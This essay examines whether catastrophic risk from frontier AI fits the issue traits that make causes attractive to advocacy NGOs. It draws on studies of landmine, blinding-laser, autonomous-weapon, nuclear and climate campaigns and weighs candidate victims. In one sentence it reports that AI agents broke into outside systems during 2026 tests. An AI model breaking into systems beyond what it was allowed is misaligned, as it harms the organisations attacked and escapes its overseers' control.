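# Why frontier AI risk fits poorly with the causes advocacy NGOs take up

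## Which traits do successful advocacy campaigns share?

Advocacy NGOs, such as Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, are non-governmental organisations that campaign to change law, policy or corporate conduct. There are far more problems than they have the staff and money to take on, and since the 1990s political scientists have tried to explain why some problems become international campaigns while others, often just as grave, do not. Part of the explanation may lie in traits of the problems themselves, such as who gets hurt, how directly and by whom, and whether a law already forbids the harm. Researchers call these traits issue attributes. The risk that the most capable AI systems could cause a catastrophe is a recent candidate for NGO campaigns, and it seems to differ on several of these traits from the causes NGOs have usually chosen.

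Anti-personnel landmines were a favourable problem for an advocacy campaign. When a farmer steps on a mine and loses a leg, one device caused the injury, and an army or a militia laid it. Humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already required armies to distinguish civilians from soldiers, which a mine cannot do. NGOs founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. By May 1997, 60 states supported a ban, according to *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 2016; first published in 1998). That December, more than 120 signed the Ottawa treaty.

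Political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink take this speed as evidence that rules against bodily harm to innocent bystanders spread most easily. They also point to causes that have little to do with the injury. In mid-1997 France and Britain, which both produced mines, endorsed the treaty, and South Africa's support under Nelson Mandela influenced other African governments. Armies had been laying mines for generations, and the injuries and the law were much the same in the mid-1980s as in 1992, so the traits do not explain the timing.

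### Keck and Sikkink's claim

*Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink's study of activists who work together across national borders, is the best-known account of the issue traits that successful campaigns share. Keck and Sikkink found that the most effective campaigns most often concerned two kinds of issue. The first is bodily harm to vulnerable people, especially when a short, clear causal chain shows who is responsible. The second is legal equality of opportunity, as in the campaign for women's votes. They reason, in a passage quoted in Price's 2003 review of the field, *Transnational Civil Society and Advocacy in World Politics*, that both kinds of issue touch beliefs and experiences that people share across cultures and political systems. International campaigns need this common ground because they can't rely on beliefs particular to one place.

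The word "especially" means that a short causal chain helps a campaign but isn't required. Accounts of the claim also differ on what the chain connects. Finnemore and Sikkink put it between cause and effect, while Bob (2009), in *New human rights issues understanding their contentious rise*, puts it between the perpetrator and the violation. A short causal chain and a clear culprit are better treated as two traits, because a harm can have one without the other. Everyone understands how a drought kills cattle, yet there may be nobody to blame for it, and a court may hold a company liable for an injury that takes twenty steps to explain.

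Keck and Sikkink's word is "vulnerable", which is weaker than "identifiable". An identifiable victim is a particular person with a name and a story, rather than a number or a probability. Later writers put more weight on identifiability. In *'Targeting Lethal Weapons'*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen (2019) find it puzzling that NGOs launched a campaign against autonomous weapons in 2013, when no readily identifiable group had suffered from them. Legal equality has little bearing on a catastrophe that would strike people whatever their legal status, though it matters for complaints about, for example, biased hiring software.

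Finnemore and Sikkink compare three movements that began in the nineteenth century or before. The campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage succeeded internationally. The temperance campaign against alcohol was also powerful and had many of the same organisers, but it never won over enough countries. Since the campaigners overlapped, their skill cannot easily account for the difference. The nature of the harm might, because drinkers hurt themselves first. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that this might also explain why rules against smoking and drinking gained force once people learned that both can harm people who did not choose them, through second-hand smoke and fetal alcohol syndrome.

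This is only suggestive, because one can fit the theory to a campaign's outcome by deciding afterwards which victims counted. Temperance campaigners, for example, talked a great deal about beaten wives and hungry children, who were vulnerable by any standard, and they won a constitutional amendment in the United States.

Price himself has doubted that the nature of an issue explains much of a campaign's success. Finnemore and Sikkink report that in his earlier research on chemical weapons, he argued that these weapons are no more terrible than others, yet are the only ones to have attracted such a prohibition. His later study of landmines gives more support to the idea that such traits matter, since he found that campaigners used graphic images of injured bodies effectively. Price also sees some merit in the common complaint that researchers in this field neglect failures. If they study mainly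 successful campaigns, they cannot tell how many failed campaigns shared the same traits.

Bob finds that in most successful appeals for international support against rights abuses, the perpetrator was a state, the abuse usually involved death, torture or discrimination, and the causal chain between the two was short. But he also describes the Dalits, once called Untouchables, who number some 250 million in South Asia and beyond and whom leading human rights organisations long slighted. Disabled people, who suffer abuse and neglect in many countries, waited until recently for a response from major NGOs. Both groups included vulnerable people and suffered serious harm, but this was not enough to win them prompt support.

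Other explanations focus on factors besides the problem itself. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen group existing accounts by whether they stress issue traits, the political moment, partnerships with sympathetic medium-sized states, or the influence of gatekeeper organisations (well-connected NGOs whose adoption of a cause leads others to take it up). They add the career interests of professional campaigners. Krause (2014), in *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics*, reviews campaigns from landmines to nuclear weapons and names uncertainty among policymakers, the possibility of reframing the issue, significant resources and strategic partnerships as key ingredients. Of these, only the possibility of reframing has much to do with the problem itself.

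Keck and Sikkink, moreover, wrote about which campaigns succeed. Issue adoption, an established organisation's decision to put a problem on its own agenda, comes earlier. NGOs probably prefer to adopt causes they expect to win, which would connect the two, but this is an assumption until someone asks them, as Charli Carpenter and her colleagues later did in focus groups.

### Grafting onto an existing rule

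The idea that an existing legal frame helps a campaign comes from work on what Price calls grafting, not from Keck and Sikkink's two-part claim. Grafting means presenting a new demand as an extension of a rule that people already accept. According to Price, one of the most powerful findings in the studies he reviews is that new international rules do better when campaigners can graft them onto old ones. His example is extrajudicial killing. Once Amnesty International and others had put it on the international agenda, rules against it followed quickly, because they derived from human rights standards that nobody needed to debate again.

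Price prefers the term "grafting" to "fit," "resonance" or "framing." He finds "fit" and "resonance" too static, as if a demand either matched the existing rules or did not, while "framing" makes it sound as if campaigners could present anything as anything. Grafting requires both an existing norm and people who work to attach a new one to it. The ban on chemical weapons drew strength from an older prohibition on poison, which helps explain why it lasted even though, in Price's view, chemical weapons were no worse than others.

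Campaigners can help create what Finnemore and Sikkink call "adjacency" to existing norms. In their example, opponents of female genital mutilation made little headway while people called the practice female circumcision, because many societies value male circumcision. Support grew after opponents renamed it and campaigned against it as a form of violence against women, which tied their demand to established human rights norms. Whether a campaign can use an existing legal frame therefore depends partly on which rules already exist and partly on how campaigners present the issue. The other traits also depend on campaigners' work, though to a lesser degree.

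A written rule may still have little effect. Bob notes that claimants can invoke a right already in a treaty and perhaps revive it, but that many such rights have attracted few resources and little attention from influential organisations.

### What each trait does for an NGO

An identifiable victim gives a campaign pictures and a story that newspapers can print and donors can respond to. The landmine campaign's images are the obvious example of pictures that attract coverage. It is a fair guess that they also raise money, though none of these studies measures this. A victim's vulnerability also forestalls the objection that the injured person took a known risk.

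A short causal chain keeps the message short. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen list the features that scholars think attract campaigners, and one is that the problem fits into one simple line. A short chain also makes the charge easier to prove, which matters a great deal to large organisations. Price observes that human rights groups depend on a reputation for accurate, disinterested information. An NGO that campaigns on a harm it cannot document risks that reputation.

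A clear culprit gives a campaign a target. Price points out that shaming and boycotts work by making an action more damaging to whoever performs it, so campaigners need someone to name. Keck and Sikkink found companies easier to influence when a damaged reputation would hurt their sales. The campaign against infant male circumcision lacked a usable culprit, and leading human rights organisations declined to take it up. Carpenter examined why in her book *"Lost" Causes* (2014). According to a review of the book on the website E-International Relations, an obviously guilty perpetrator is one of the features she thinks improve a cause's chances, and here the perpetrators appeared to be parents. Amnesty International would also have had to act without medical proof that the procedure was harmful, while the World Health Organization was promoting it to reduce the spread of HIV.

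Campaigners who can appeal to an existing legal framework don't have to argue over principle. They can say that a government has broken a promise, or that a company should obey a rule that others obey. In some countries, they can also go to court.

### Frontier AI catastrophic risk

Frontier AI catastrophic risk is the chance that the most capable AI systems contribute to mass death or a lasting loss of human control, through misuse or through their own actions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, discusses both routes. In misuse, a person or group uses a system to cause harm, for example by getting its help to make a biological weapon. In loss of control, AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way for people to regain it. The report also covers systemic risks, such as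 effects on employment, most of which would not be catastrophic in this sense.

Experts disagree about how likely these risks are, most of all about loss of control, which some researchers consider implausible and others take seriously enough to want precautions now. Whoever is right, an NGO campaigning on these risks would be asking supporters to act on a forecast, when much of its standing comes from documenting things that have already happened.

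### What counts as good, partial and poor fit

None of these scholars sets a threshold for how short a chain must be or how clear the culprit must be. The cut-offs below are judgements based on their examples.

| Trait | Good fit | Partial fit | Poor fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily harm to identifiable vulnerable people | Particular people have died or suffered injury, and they had little means of protecting themselves | Physical harm has occurred but its victims are hard to single out, or it threatens a recognisable group that it has not yet struck | The harm is a probability spread over everyone |
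| Short causal chain | One or two steps lead from an act to the injury, and a layperson can follow them without trusting an expert | There are several steps, all of which have happened somewhere | At least one necessary step has never happened, or experts dispute that it can |
| Clear culprit | A named firm, state or person did the harmful act and could stop doing it | Several parties share the blame, or the accused has a serious case for pointing at someone else | Nobody in particular did it, or the blame falls on the victims, their families or society at large |
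| Existing legal frame | A widely accepted rule already covers harm of this kind, and the demand extends it to a new case | A related rule covers only part of the demand, or binds only some of those who matter | The demand needs a new principle |

Landmines score well on three of the four rows. They score slightly less well on the culprit because, after a long civil war, nobody may know which side laid a given mine. The campaign dealt with this by targeting the states that made and used the weapon. Infant circumcision scores poorly in the same row.

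The scores do not add up to a total, because this literature gives no way to tell how much a strong victim story can make up for a missing law, or whether one very poor score is enough to make a cause fail. The scores apply to the problem as it stands today, before anyone has renamed it or emphasized a different aspect of it. Otherwise, a campaign's skill would count as a trait of the problem. Misuse and loss of control need separate scores wherever they differ, because misuse involves a human attacker and loss of control may not.

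## How well do these traits predict which causes NGOs take up?

In autumn 2009, a team of political scientists put this question to people who choose which causes NGOs take up. *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda* (Carpenter, Duygulu, Montgomery and colleagues, 2014) reports on six focus groups with 43 officials from 39 organisations. All of them worked in human security, a loose field that includes arms control, humanitarian relief, human rights and development. The researchers were interested in the gatekeeper organisations at the centre of the field's network.

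The groups discussed why problems get attention in general and particular problems the network had neglected. The researchers sorted the remarks into five kinds of explanation: the campaigners who promote the problem, the organisation that might adopt it, the wider political context, the traits of the problem, and relations within the network.

The officials emphasized different factors when they discussed specific problems. In the general discussion, political context took up 45 percent of the talk, issue traits 16 percent and network relations 14 percent. When the officials discussed an actual neglected problem, context fell to 27 percent, while issue traits rose to 33 percent and network relations to 21 percent. In a short summary of the study, Carpenter wrote that practitioners "pay lip-service to a confluence of factors" much like those in the scholarly literature, but that factors within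 the network are especially important.

The doubling of talk about issue traits is the most direct evidence that traits affect adoption as well as success, but it only shows what people talk about, which may not be what drove their decisions. An official who turned a cause down may find it easier to say that the evidence was weak than that a partner organisation would have objected. Anyone asked "why has nobody taken this up?" will also naturally look for something wrong with the problem.

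The sorting was also rough, with the coders' agreement at 0.47 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is complete agreement. If an official said that a problem was too controversial for the organisation's partners, one coder could reasonably file this under issue traits and another under network relations. Such disagreements cast more doubt on the seven-point rise in talk about the network than on the doubling of talk about traits.

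Carpenter and her colleagues nevertheless conclude that network relations may matter more than traits, because they shape how officials perceive traits. The percentages alone would not support this, since even in the specific discussions officials spent more time on political context than on the network. The argument depends on how officials judge whether a problem has clear victims or a short causal chain. Few have time to study the problem themselves, so they probably look at what respected organisations have said about it. If Human Rights Watch treats a harm as proven, everyone else sees the causal chain as short. On this view, an outsider can assess a problem's traits quite accurately and still misjudge its chances of being taken up, because the officials who decide assess those traits differently.

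### The trouble with studying successes

Most research on issue traits started from campaigns that won. If nine out of ten successful campaigns had identifiable victims, but so did nine out of ten problems that NGOs ignored, the trait would predict nothing. Looking only at the successful campaigns would miss this, a mistake statisticians call selection on the dependent variable. *Roles and Realities*, an article in *Foreign Policy Analysis*, criticizes research on international norms as a whole for this mistake.

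Larger samples do not necessarily remove this selection bias. Duygulu Elcim (2015), in *The Effects of Using Security Frames on Global Agenda Setting*, compared 38 international campaigns and judged that 27 had fully succeeded in getting their problem onto the global agenda. But she built on an earlier collection, by the political scientist Joshua Busby, that left out problems which never attracted a certain level of attention. Her success rate therefore can't be used to estimate the odds for a problem that nobody has yet taken up.

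One remedy is to study a neglected problem directly. For *Studying Issue (Non)-Adoption in Transnational Advocacy Networks*, Carpenter (2007) asked humanitarian practitioners about the stigma suffered by children born of wartime rape. These children are among the most vulnerable victims, yet the problem had received little advocacy. Carpenter attributes this more to dynamics across networks of organisations than to dynamics within any one network. The case also fits the trait account better than it first appears to, because the people who stigmatise these children are often their own relatives and neighbours, whom a campaign can't easily shame.

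If NGOs ignored even one problem that had a certain trait, that trait is not enough to secure adoption. Nor is a trait necessary if they adopted even one problem that lacked it. Blinding lasers, autonomous weapons, nuclear weapons and climate change are useful for testing whether traits are necessary, because each lacked a trait that landmines had.

### Blinding lasers

In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare that using laser weapons against people was illegal. They failed. According to Doswald-Beck (1996), in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, a few states wanted the weapons and most of the others thought they were science fiction. Doswald-Beck was a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which led the later effort to ban the weapons, so hers is an insider's account.

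The ICRC held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991 to find out whether anyone was likely to make the weapons in quantity, whether they would really blind people and whether the law already forbade them. The experts disagreed about the law. An old rule prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, but many government officials doubted that any law could limit the injuries one soldier inflicts on another in battle, though they readily accepted that civilians needed protection. Opponents of a ban also argued that it was better to be blinded than killed. The ICRC took this argument seriously and spent much of the third meeting comparing the effects of different disabilities.

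Blinding laser weapons had no victims yet, and the likely ones were soldiers, so the ICRC made its case with people blinded in other ways. In September 1994 it published an eight-page brochure whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. The World Blind Union and the Blinded Veterans Association, whose members knew from other causes what blindness was like, joined the call for a ban.

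Events in 1995 made the threat easier to believe. At an arms fair that spring, the Chinese company Norinco marketed a "Portable Laser Disturber", with a leaflet advertising that it could injure an enemy's eyes. The United States Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people up to a kilometre away. Doswald-Beck thinks both developments helped the campaign because ministries could no longer regard the weapons as distant. Human Rights Watch published a report on American laser programmes in May. In July, 51 members of Congress wrote to the Secretary of Defense, and on 1 September the Pentagon dropped its opposition. States adopted the ban on 13 October.

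The campaign to ban laser weapons, which had no victims, also depended on the attention that landmine victims attracted. Governments had called the 1995 conference to strengthen the rules on mines after an outcry by NGOs, and Sweden had to press hard to get a possible new protocol on lasers onto the agenda. The European Parliament and the Organization of African Unity both endorsed the laser ban in resolutions on landmines. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, the laser ban was the only one of the conference's two main tasks that the delegates completed.

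One reason is that states gave up little. The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) bans the use and transfer of lasers "specifically designed" to blind the naked eye permanently. Armies could keep lasers for finding ranges and marking targets, even if these blinded someone by accident. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the protocol has no verification system and does not prevent anyone from developing or stockpiling these weapons.

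Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* (2015), a memorandum to diplomats, stated that nobody, including states outside the protocol, had produced blinding lasers or used them in armed conflict, and suggested that stigma may have contributed. Human Rights Watch had campaigned for this ban and was asking for another, so it had reason to credit the protocol. The memorandum also gave an explanation for the militaries' consent based on self-interest. The weapons would have been cheap and would have spread quickly, so a rich country's advantage would not have lasted, and many officers concluded that they would be better off if nobody had them.

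### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without a person controlling each attack. Carpenter and her colleagues raised them as one of the neglected problems in the 2009 focus groups, and within four years they had become the subject of a global campaign. Carpenter describes how this happened in World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*. A small group of specialists had been warning about the weapons since 2004, but established organisations had virtually ignored them. In 2012, Human Rights Watch published a report calling for a ban, and within a month nine well-known organisations had joined the steering committee of a new campaign. It launched in London in April 2013, and 29 organisations had signed up by mid-May.

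Fully autonomous weapons had no victims between 2004 and 2012. The technology advanced, and the growing use of remote-controlled drones made armed robots easier to imagine, but a few months of such change in 2012 can hardly explain why so many organisations joined at once. Human Rights Watch's role as gatekeeper is a better explanation. It had credibility from the landmine and cluster munition campaigns, and its report distinguished fully autonomous weapons from drones, which earlier critics had often confused with them.

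Carpenter also asks why campaigners chose a weapon that did not yet exist over depleted uranium munitions, which critics blame for illness among thousands of people in war zones, or drones, which had far more public attention. If NGOs chose causes based on actual victims and public concern, either would have been a more obvious choice.

The campaign has achieved much less on policy. A week of UN talks in Geneva in 2026 ended without an agreement to negotiate a treaty, as Khaama Press reported in *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, and any one country can block a decision because the forum works by consensus. The delegates agreed to keep working towards a possible set of rules, binding or not, by 2028. By the time of the talks, weapons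 with some autonomous functions had caused concern in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. The harm had become more concrete since 2013, but this had not persuaded the opposing states.

The choice of forum may have delayed the campaign against autonomous weapons. Landmine and cluster munition campaigners each moved to a separate process, open only to willing states, after one failure in the consensus forum. The autonomous weapons campaigners stayed in the consensus forum through two conference cycles over ten years, according to World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’*, which attributes part of the delay to the COVID-19 pandemic.

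The legal argument for banning autonomous weapons also had a weakness. Campaigners based it on the rule that armies must distinguish civilians from combatants, as the landmine campaign had done. Mines will never be able to do this, but autonomous weapons might learn to, and Rosert and Sauer point out in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* that the weapons would then become acceptable on the campaign's own reasoning. They recommend putting human dignity first instead. That argument would still hold if the technology improved, but it has less settled law behind it.

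### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons have had identifiable victims since 1945. Survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki have told their stories for decades, and people who lived near test sites later joined them. Governments nonetheless discussed the weapons mostly in terms of deterrence and the balance of forces, and states without nuclear weapons had little standing on those subjects.

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, founded in 2007, and a group of sympathetic governments shifted the discussion to the effects of nuclear weapons on people. At conferences in Norway, Mexico and Austria in 2013 and 2014, delegates heard from survivors and discussed what a nuclear explosion does to a city and whether anyone could treat the wounded. In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

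NGOs took up nuclear disarmament long before the new emphasis, so it cannot explain why they adopted the cause. It might explain the treaty, since it gave governments without nuclear weapons a reason to negotiate among themselves. Campaigners hoped the treaty would gradually make the weapons disreputable, an effect that is slow and hard to measure. The treaty has had no direct effect on the nine arsenals. The governments that hold them believed their security depended on the weapons, and that belief outweighed the short chain from bomb to death, the list of only nine known possessors and the testimony of survivors.

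Political conditions have since turned against all these campaigns, even though bombs and mines cause the same injuries as they did in 2017. *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a guide to campaigning "in challenging times" from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, advises campaigners on messages, partners and targets while humanitarian disarmament itself is under strain.

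### Climate change

Around 1990, when climate change became a major cause for NGOs, it had almost none of the expected traits. Most of the harm lay in the future. The link between car exhaust and a flood depended on atmospheric chemistry and computer models that few people understood, and some scientists doubted that warming was detectable yet. Everyone who burned fuel shared some of the blame. Environmental organisations took it up anyway and formed an international network in 1989, three years before governments signed the UN climate convention. Duygulu Elcim counts the campaign as a success both at reaching the global agenda and at getting governments to commit publicly. She defines commitment as a public pledge or a treaty signature, and treats what governments then do about it as a separate stage.

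Climate change clearly fell within the remit of existing environmental groups. Groups such as Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth employed people who could read the science and had members who expected them to act on it. They didn't need the kind of evidence human rights organisations use, with named victims and a documented abuse. Most human rights organisations made climate change a priority only much later. The traits that Keck and Sikkink identified may predict which causes human rights organisations take up better than they predict the causes of advocacy NGOs in general.

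Climate campaigns gained named claimants later, mostly in court. In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a Greenpeace-backed association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women, who argued that heatwaves are especially dangerous at their age. The court held that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life by doing too little about its emissions. The case tied climate policy to a right that dated from 1950 and gave a diffuse harm identifiable victims.

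The details of the case give less support to the idea of the identifiable victim. The older women were probably invaluable for press coverage, but the court rejected the claims that four of them brought as individuals, because none had shown that climate change affected her severely enough to count as a victim under the European Convention. The association won because the court let it act on behalf of a group. The judgment also didn't settle Swiss policy, since both chambers of parliament soon declared that the country was already doing enough.

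### Can a security threat stand in for a victim?

Campaigners who have no victims to show sometimes present their problem as a threat to national or international security. Some scholars think this makes governments more likely to act, and Duygulu Elcim set out to test that claim with her 38 campaigns. She counted a campaign as using a security frame if, for example, it called the problem a security threat or asked the UN Security Council to deal with it.

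Campaigns that used a security frame succeeded only slightly more often than those that did not. Four of the five that used one at the first stage got fully onto the global agenda, compared with 23 of the 33 that did not. At the next stage, four of eight won full political commitment, compared with ten of 24. With so few cases, one campaign more or less would change the comparison. Campaigners also choose their frames to suit the problem and the audience, so even a large gap would not have shown that the frame caused the result. Duygulu Elcim concludes that security language is neither necessary nor sufficient for success.

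Framing an issue as a security threat has had mixed results. In January 2000 American leaders took AIDS to the Security Council, which had never before debated a health problem, and Duygulu Elcim sees a clear link between this and the political commitments that followed. The campaign against the illegal wildlife trade tied poaching to organised crime and national security but, by her measure, failed to reach the agenda. The campaign on small arms reached the agenda with human rights and humanitarian arguments, although small arms would seem a natural security issue. It turned to security arguments later and had only partial success.

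All five campaigns that used a security frame at the first stage combined it with another, such as human rights or development. Duygulu Elcim calls this multivocalization, and thinks it helps campaigners recruit allies as well as persuade governments. She also notes that a security frame may attract an audience because it leaves out other concerns. A government may be happy to discuss a threat to stability if that lets it avoid discussing its human rights record.

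### Scoring the causes

The table uses the cut-offs for good, partial and poor fit set out earlier. It scores each problem as it stood when the main campaign began, before anyone had reframed it.

| Cause | Identifiable victims | Short causal chain | Clear culprit | Existing legal frame | Adoption by NGOs | Change in policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines (1992) | Good | Good | Partial | Good | Strong | Ban treaty in 1997, without the United States, Russia or China |
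| Blinding lasers (1994) | Partial | Good | Partial | Partial | Modest and late, with the ICRC in the lead | Narrow ban in 1995, with American support |
| Nuclear weapons (2007) | Partial | Good | Good | Partial | Strong, and decades old | Ban treaty in 2017, without any nuclear-armed state |
| Climate change (about 1990) | Poor | Poor | Partial | Partial | Strong, at first among environmental groups | Several treaties, with weak enforcement |
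| Autonomous weapons (2012) | Poor | Poor | Partial | Partial | Weak until 2012, then strong | Years of talks, no binding rules |

Some of these scores are debatable. Nuclear weapons would get "good" for victims if we counted only the people bombed in 1945, but the campaign aims to prevent a future war whose victims nobody can name. Blinding lasers get "good" for the causal chain, although no army had used them in battle, because the only missing step was a soldier's decision to fire. The causal chain for autonomous weapons has a more serious gap, because experts disagreed about what the machines would do.

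NGOs eventually adopted all five causes in the table, so it cannot show what separates adopted causes from ignored ones. It does show that adoption doesn't require identifiable victims or a short causal chain, since climate change and autonomous weapons had neither. All five causes threaten people's bodies or lives, but adoption may not require that either. Duygulu Elcim's list of campaigns that reached the global agenda includes Jubilee 2000, which sought to cancel the debts of poor countries.

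A short chain looks more helpful for changing policy, since all three causes that had one led to a ban. Yet the weapons' military value explains the results at least as well. Governments banned blinding lasers, which they could easily do without, and the states that most valued nuclear weapons and landmines stayed outside those treaties. An existing legal frame also helps, though campaigners can manage with a weak one. The European Parliament invoked the Martens Clause when it condemned blinding lasers in 1995. The clause, first written in 1899, protects people in war under "the principles of humanity" where no treaty covers their case. That was enough to begin a legal argument, but states still had to write a new protocol to settle it.

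Identifiable victims are the easiest of these traits to replace. Soldiers blinded by gas in an earlier war stood in for the potential victims of laser weapons, and survivors of the 1945 atomic bombings stood in for those of a future nuclear war. Both substitutes worked because they had the same injuries that the weapons would cause.

The culprit is harder to replace. No cause in the table scores "poor" on this trait, while several neglected causes do badly on it. Parents have their sons circumcised, neighbours shun children born of rape, and private citizens commit much of the abuse of Dalits. The campaign against female genital mutilation is a partial exception, because it won broad support even though families arrange the cutting. But campaigners could press governments to outlaw the practice, just as the Swiss women sued a state for failing to regulate emissions that came mostly from other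 people. NGOs seem to need a party with the power to stop the harm and a reason to care about criticism, whether or not that party caused the harm.

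## Who are the victims of frontier AI risk?

Catastrophic risk from frontier AI has no victims yet, so an NGO that took it up would have to decide whom to speak for. It could speak for everyone alive, future generations, children, or people whom criminals have harmed using AI. Only the crime victims have already been hurt, and mostly in ways that differ from the harm the campaign would be trying to prevent.

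### Everyone alive

If AI systems contributed to mass death, the harm would clearly be bodily, but no such event has happened, and nobody can say who would die in one. In the worst case, the victims would be everyone in the world rather than a particular group.

The victims would not be especially vulnerable either, since people are vulnerable only by comparison with others who can protect themselves better. Extinction would kill rich and poor alike. A smaller catastrophe would probably hit the poor harder, because an engineered virus, for example, would kill more people where there are few hospitals. Bliss (2024) interviewed 53 people for *Existential Advocacy*, a study of lawyers who work on extinction-level risks, AI above all. The interviewees regularly pointed out that the harm would follow existing global inequalities. But billions of people lack good hospitals, and any pandemic would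 threaten them, whether or not AI had helped to cause it.

An NGO addressing a threat to everyone also has no constituency, meaning a group who share a grievance, can tell the NGO what they want and can complain when it misrepresents them. The blind veterans who joined the call to ban laser weapons were a constituency. "Everyone" includes people who build AI systems, own shares in AI companies or think the danger is imaginary, and many of them would object to an NGO that claimed to speak for them.

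There is also no survivor testimony, because no AI catastrophe has happened. A human rights researcher typically interviews survivors, checks their accounts against each other and against medical records, and publishes the result. Engineers and scientists can describe what a system did in a test, or what a company chose to ignore, and this is useful evidence of danger. But an NGO could not vouch for it in the way it vouches for a survivor's account.

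### Future generations

Many of the advocates in Bliss's study think of future people as their main constituency. Bliss cites one estimate that there could be 10^16 future human lives, or ten million billion.

Extinction would prevent future people from existing, and philosophers disagree about whether that can harm anyone. A permanent loss of human control might be different, because people could be born into it and suffer. A campaigner would have to explain all this before asking for anything.

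Future people also cannot instruct anyone. As one of Bliss's interviewees put it, "they don't get to chime in because: no time travel." Some of the lawyers denied that they represented future generations at all, because a lawyer's duties to a client can't extend to people who are unable to communicate. Others worried that values change so much over centuries that nobody can know what future people will want. They answered that future people will surely want their basic needs met and will want earlier generations to have left their options open.

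These answers are good enough for opposing extinction, which hardly requires a client's instructions, but they help less with the specific demands a campaign would make. Suppose an NGO asks for a five-year pause in training more capable systems. It can argue that future people would want the chance to exist, and a company can reply that they would also want the medicines and wealth that AI might bring, but neither can ask future people what they would prefer.

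Bliss's interviewees saw the danger of hearing only what they wanted to hear. One proposed "internal accountability", in which advocates rely on the integrity of their own moral reasoning because no living constituency can correct them. Some compared their spending with the needs of people alive now, noting that the $5,000 spent on an event could instead have saved a child from a preventable illness. These are serious checks, but outsiders have to trust that advocates apply them.

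It is not unusual for advocacy groups to represent those who can't speak for themselves. Animal welfare groups do this without the animals' authorisation, but they can film a hen in a cage, whereas groups campaigning on frontier AI risk can't show its victims in the same way.

### Children

Children seem to offer a way around the problem, because they are alive now and will see more of the future than adults will. In 1993 the Philippine Supreme Court allowed a group of children to sue over logging on behalf of themselves and future generations. *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested* (Erlandsson, 2021) lists reasons people might prefer to help the young. Adults see children as dependent, almost never blame them for their plight and expect them to have more healthy years ahead.

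If a campaign put a ten-year-old on a stage and named her, she would still be uninjured, and an AI catastrophe would be about as likely to kill her parents as to kill her. She would lose more years of life, but she is not more vulnerable than they are. Young climate claimants, by contrast, could describe heat and smoke they had already lived through. Some families do blame AI chatbots for a child's death, but those deaths were not part of a catastrophe, and a campaign would have to argue that the two are connected.

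### People harmed by AI-assisted crime

Criminals use AI to imitate a relative's voice on the phone and to make fake nude pictures of real people. The victims are identifiable people, and many of them, such as pensioners and teenage girls, are vulnerable.

Most of the harm, however, is not physical. Fraud takes people's money, and a fake nude picture humiliates its victim. Either may drive someone to self-harm, but the physical harm is then indirect. An attack on a hospital's computers could kill patients, though it would be hard to show that the deaths would not have happened without AI, since criminals were attacking hospitals before they had it.

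The larger difficulty is that people can learn little about a catastrophe from these crimes. Voice cloning doesn't need the most capable systems. Soldiers blinded by gas stood in for the victims of blinding lasers, but a man who has lost his savings to a cloned voice can't do the same for the victims of an engineered pandemic. Survivors of earlier chemical or biological attacks, such as the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, would be better stand-ins for the victims of misuse, even though AI played no part in those attacks. There are no obvious stand-ins for the victims of loss of control. In 2026 AI agents broke into outside systems during tests, but the victims were organisations.

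A campaign may also want something different from what the victim wants. Bliss's interviewees expected this problem in court, where a case chosen for its effect on the distant future might do little for the client, or even harm her interests. For example, a woman defrauded by someone using a cloned voice wants her money back. If the company offers it, she has good reason to settle, which would end the case the campaign wanted to pursue.

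| Candidate victims | Is the harm bodily? | Has it happened? | Can a campaign name them? | Are they more vulnerable than others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone alive | Yes | No | Not in a way that singles anyone out | No, except in catastrophes that some people can escape |
| Future generations | Unclear for extinction | No | No | Yes, in that they have no vote or voice |
| Children | Yes | No | Yes, as people at risk | In general yes, but not to extinction |
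| Victims of AI-assisted crime | Seldom | Yes | Yes | Often |

No row in the table lists identifiable victims comparable to the people landmines had injured. By the cut-offs set out earlier, catastrophic risk from frontier AI is a poor fit on this trait, for both misuse and loss of control, because the harm is still only possible and the risk is spread over everyone.

### Do people give more to identifiable victims?

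How much this matters depends partly on whether identifiable victims really attract more help. Psychologists have studied this mainly by asking people for money.

Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, ran four experiments around a university in Pennsylvania. They paid people $5 for an unrelated survey, then gave them a letter inviting them to donate some of the money to Save the Children. One version had a photograph and short description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger. The other gave statistics, such as the three million children affected by food shortages in Malawi. Among the 121 people in the first experiment, those who only read about Rokia gave $2.83 on average, compared with $1.17 for those who only read the statistics. The type of victim accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in gifts that the experiment's other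 factors left unexplained (a partial eta squared of 0.06).

Half the participants had first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. The lesson cut the average gift to Rokia to $1.36, while gifts to the statistical victims barely changed. In the third experiment, with 159 people, adding the statistics to Rokia's letter reduced the average gift from $2.38 to $1.43. In the fourth, people gave Rokia less after doing arithmetic problems than after answering questions about their feelings. If these results are right, an NGO that opened with a named victim and then explained the probabilities would lose much of the extra money the victim's story had brought in.

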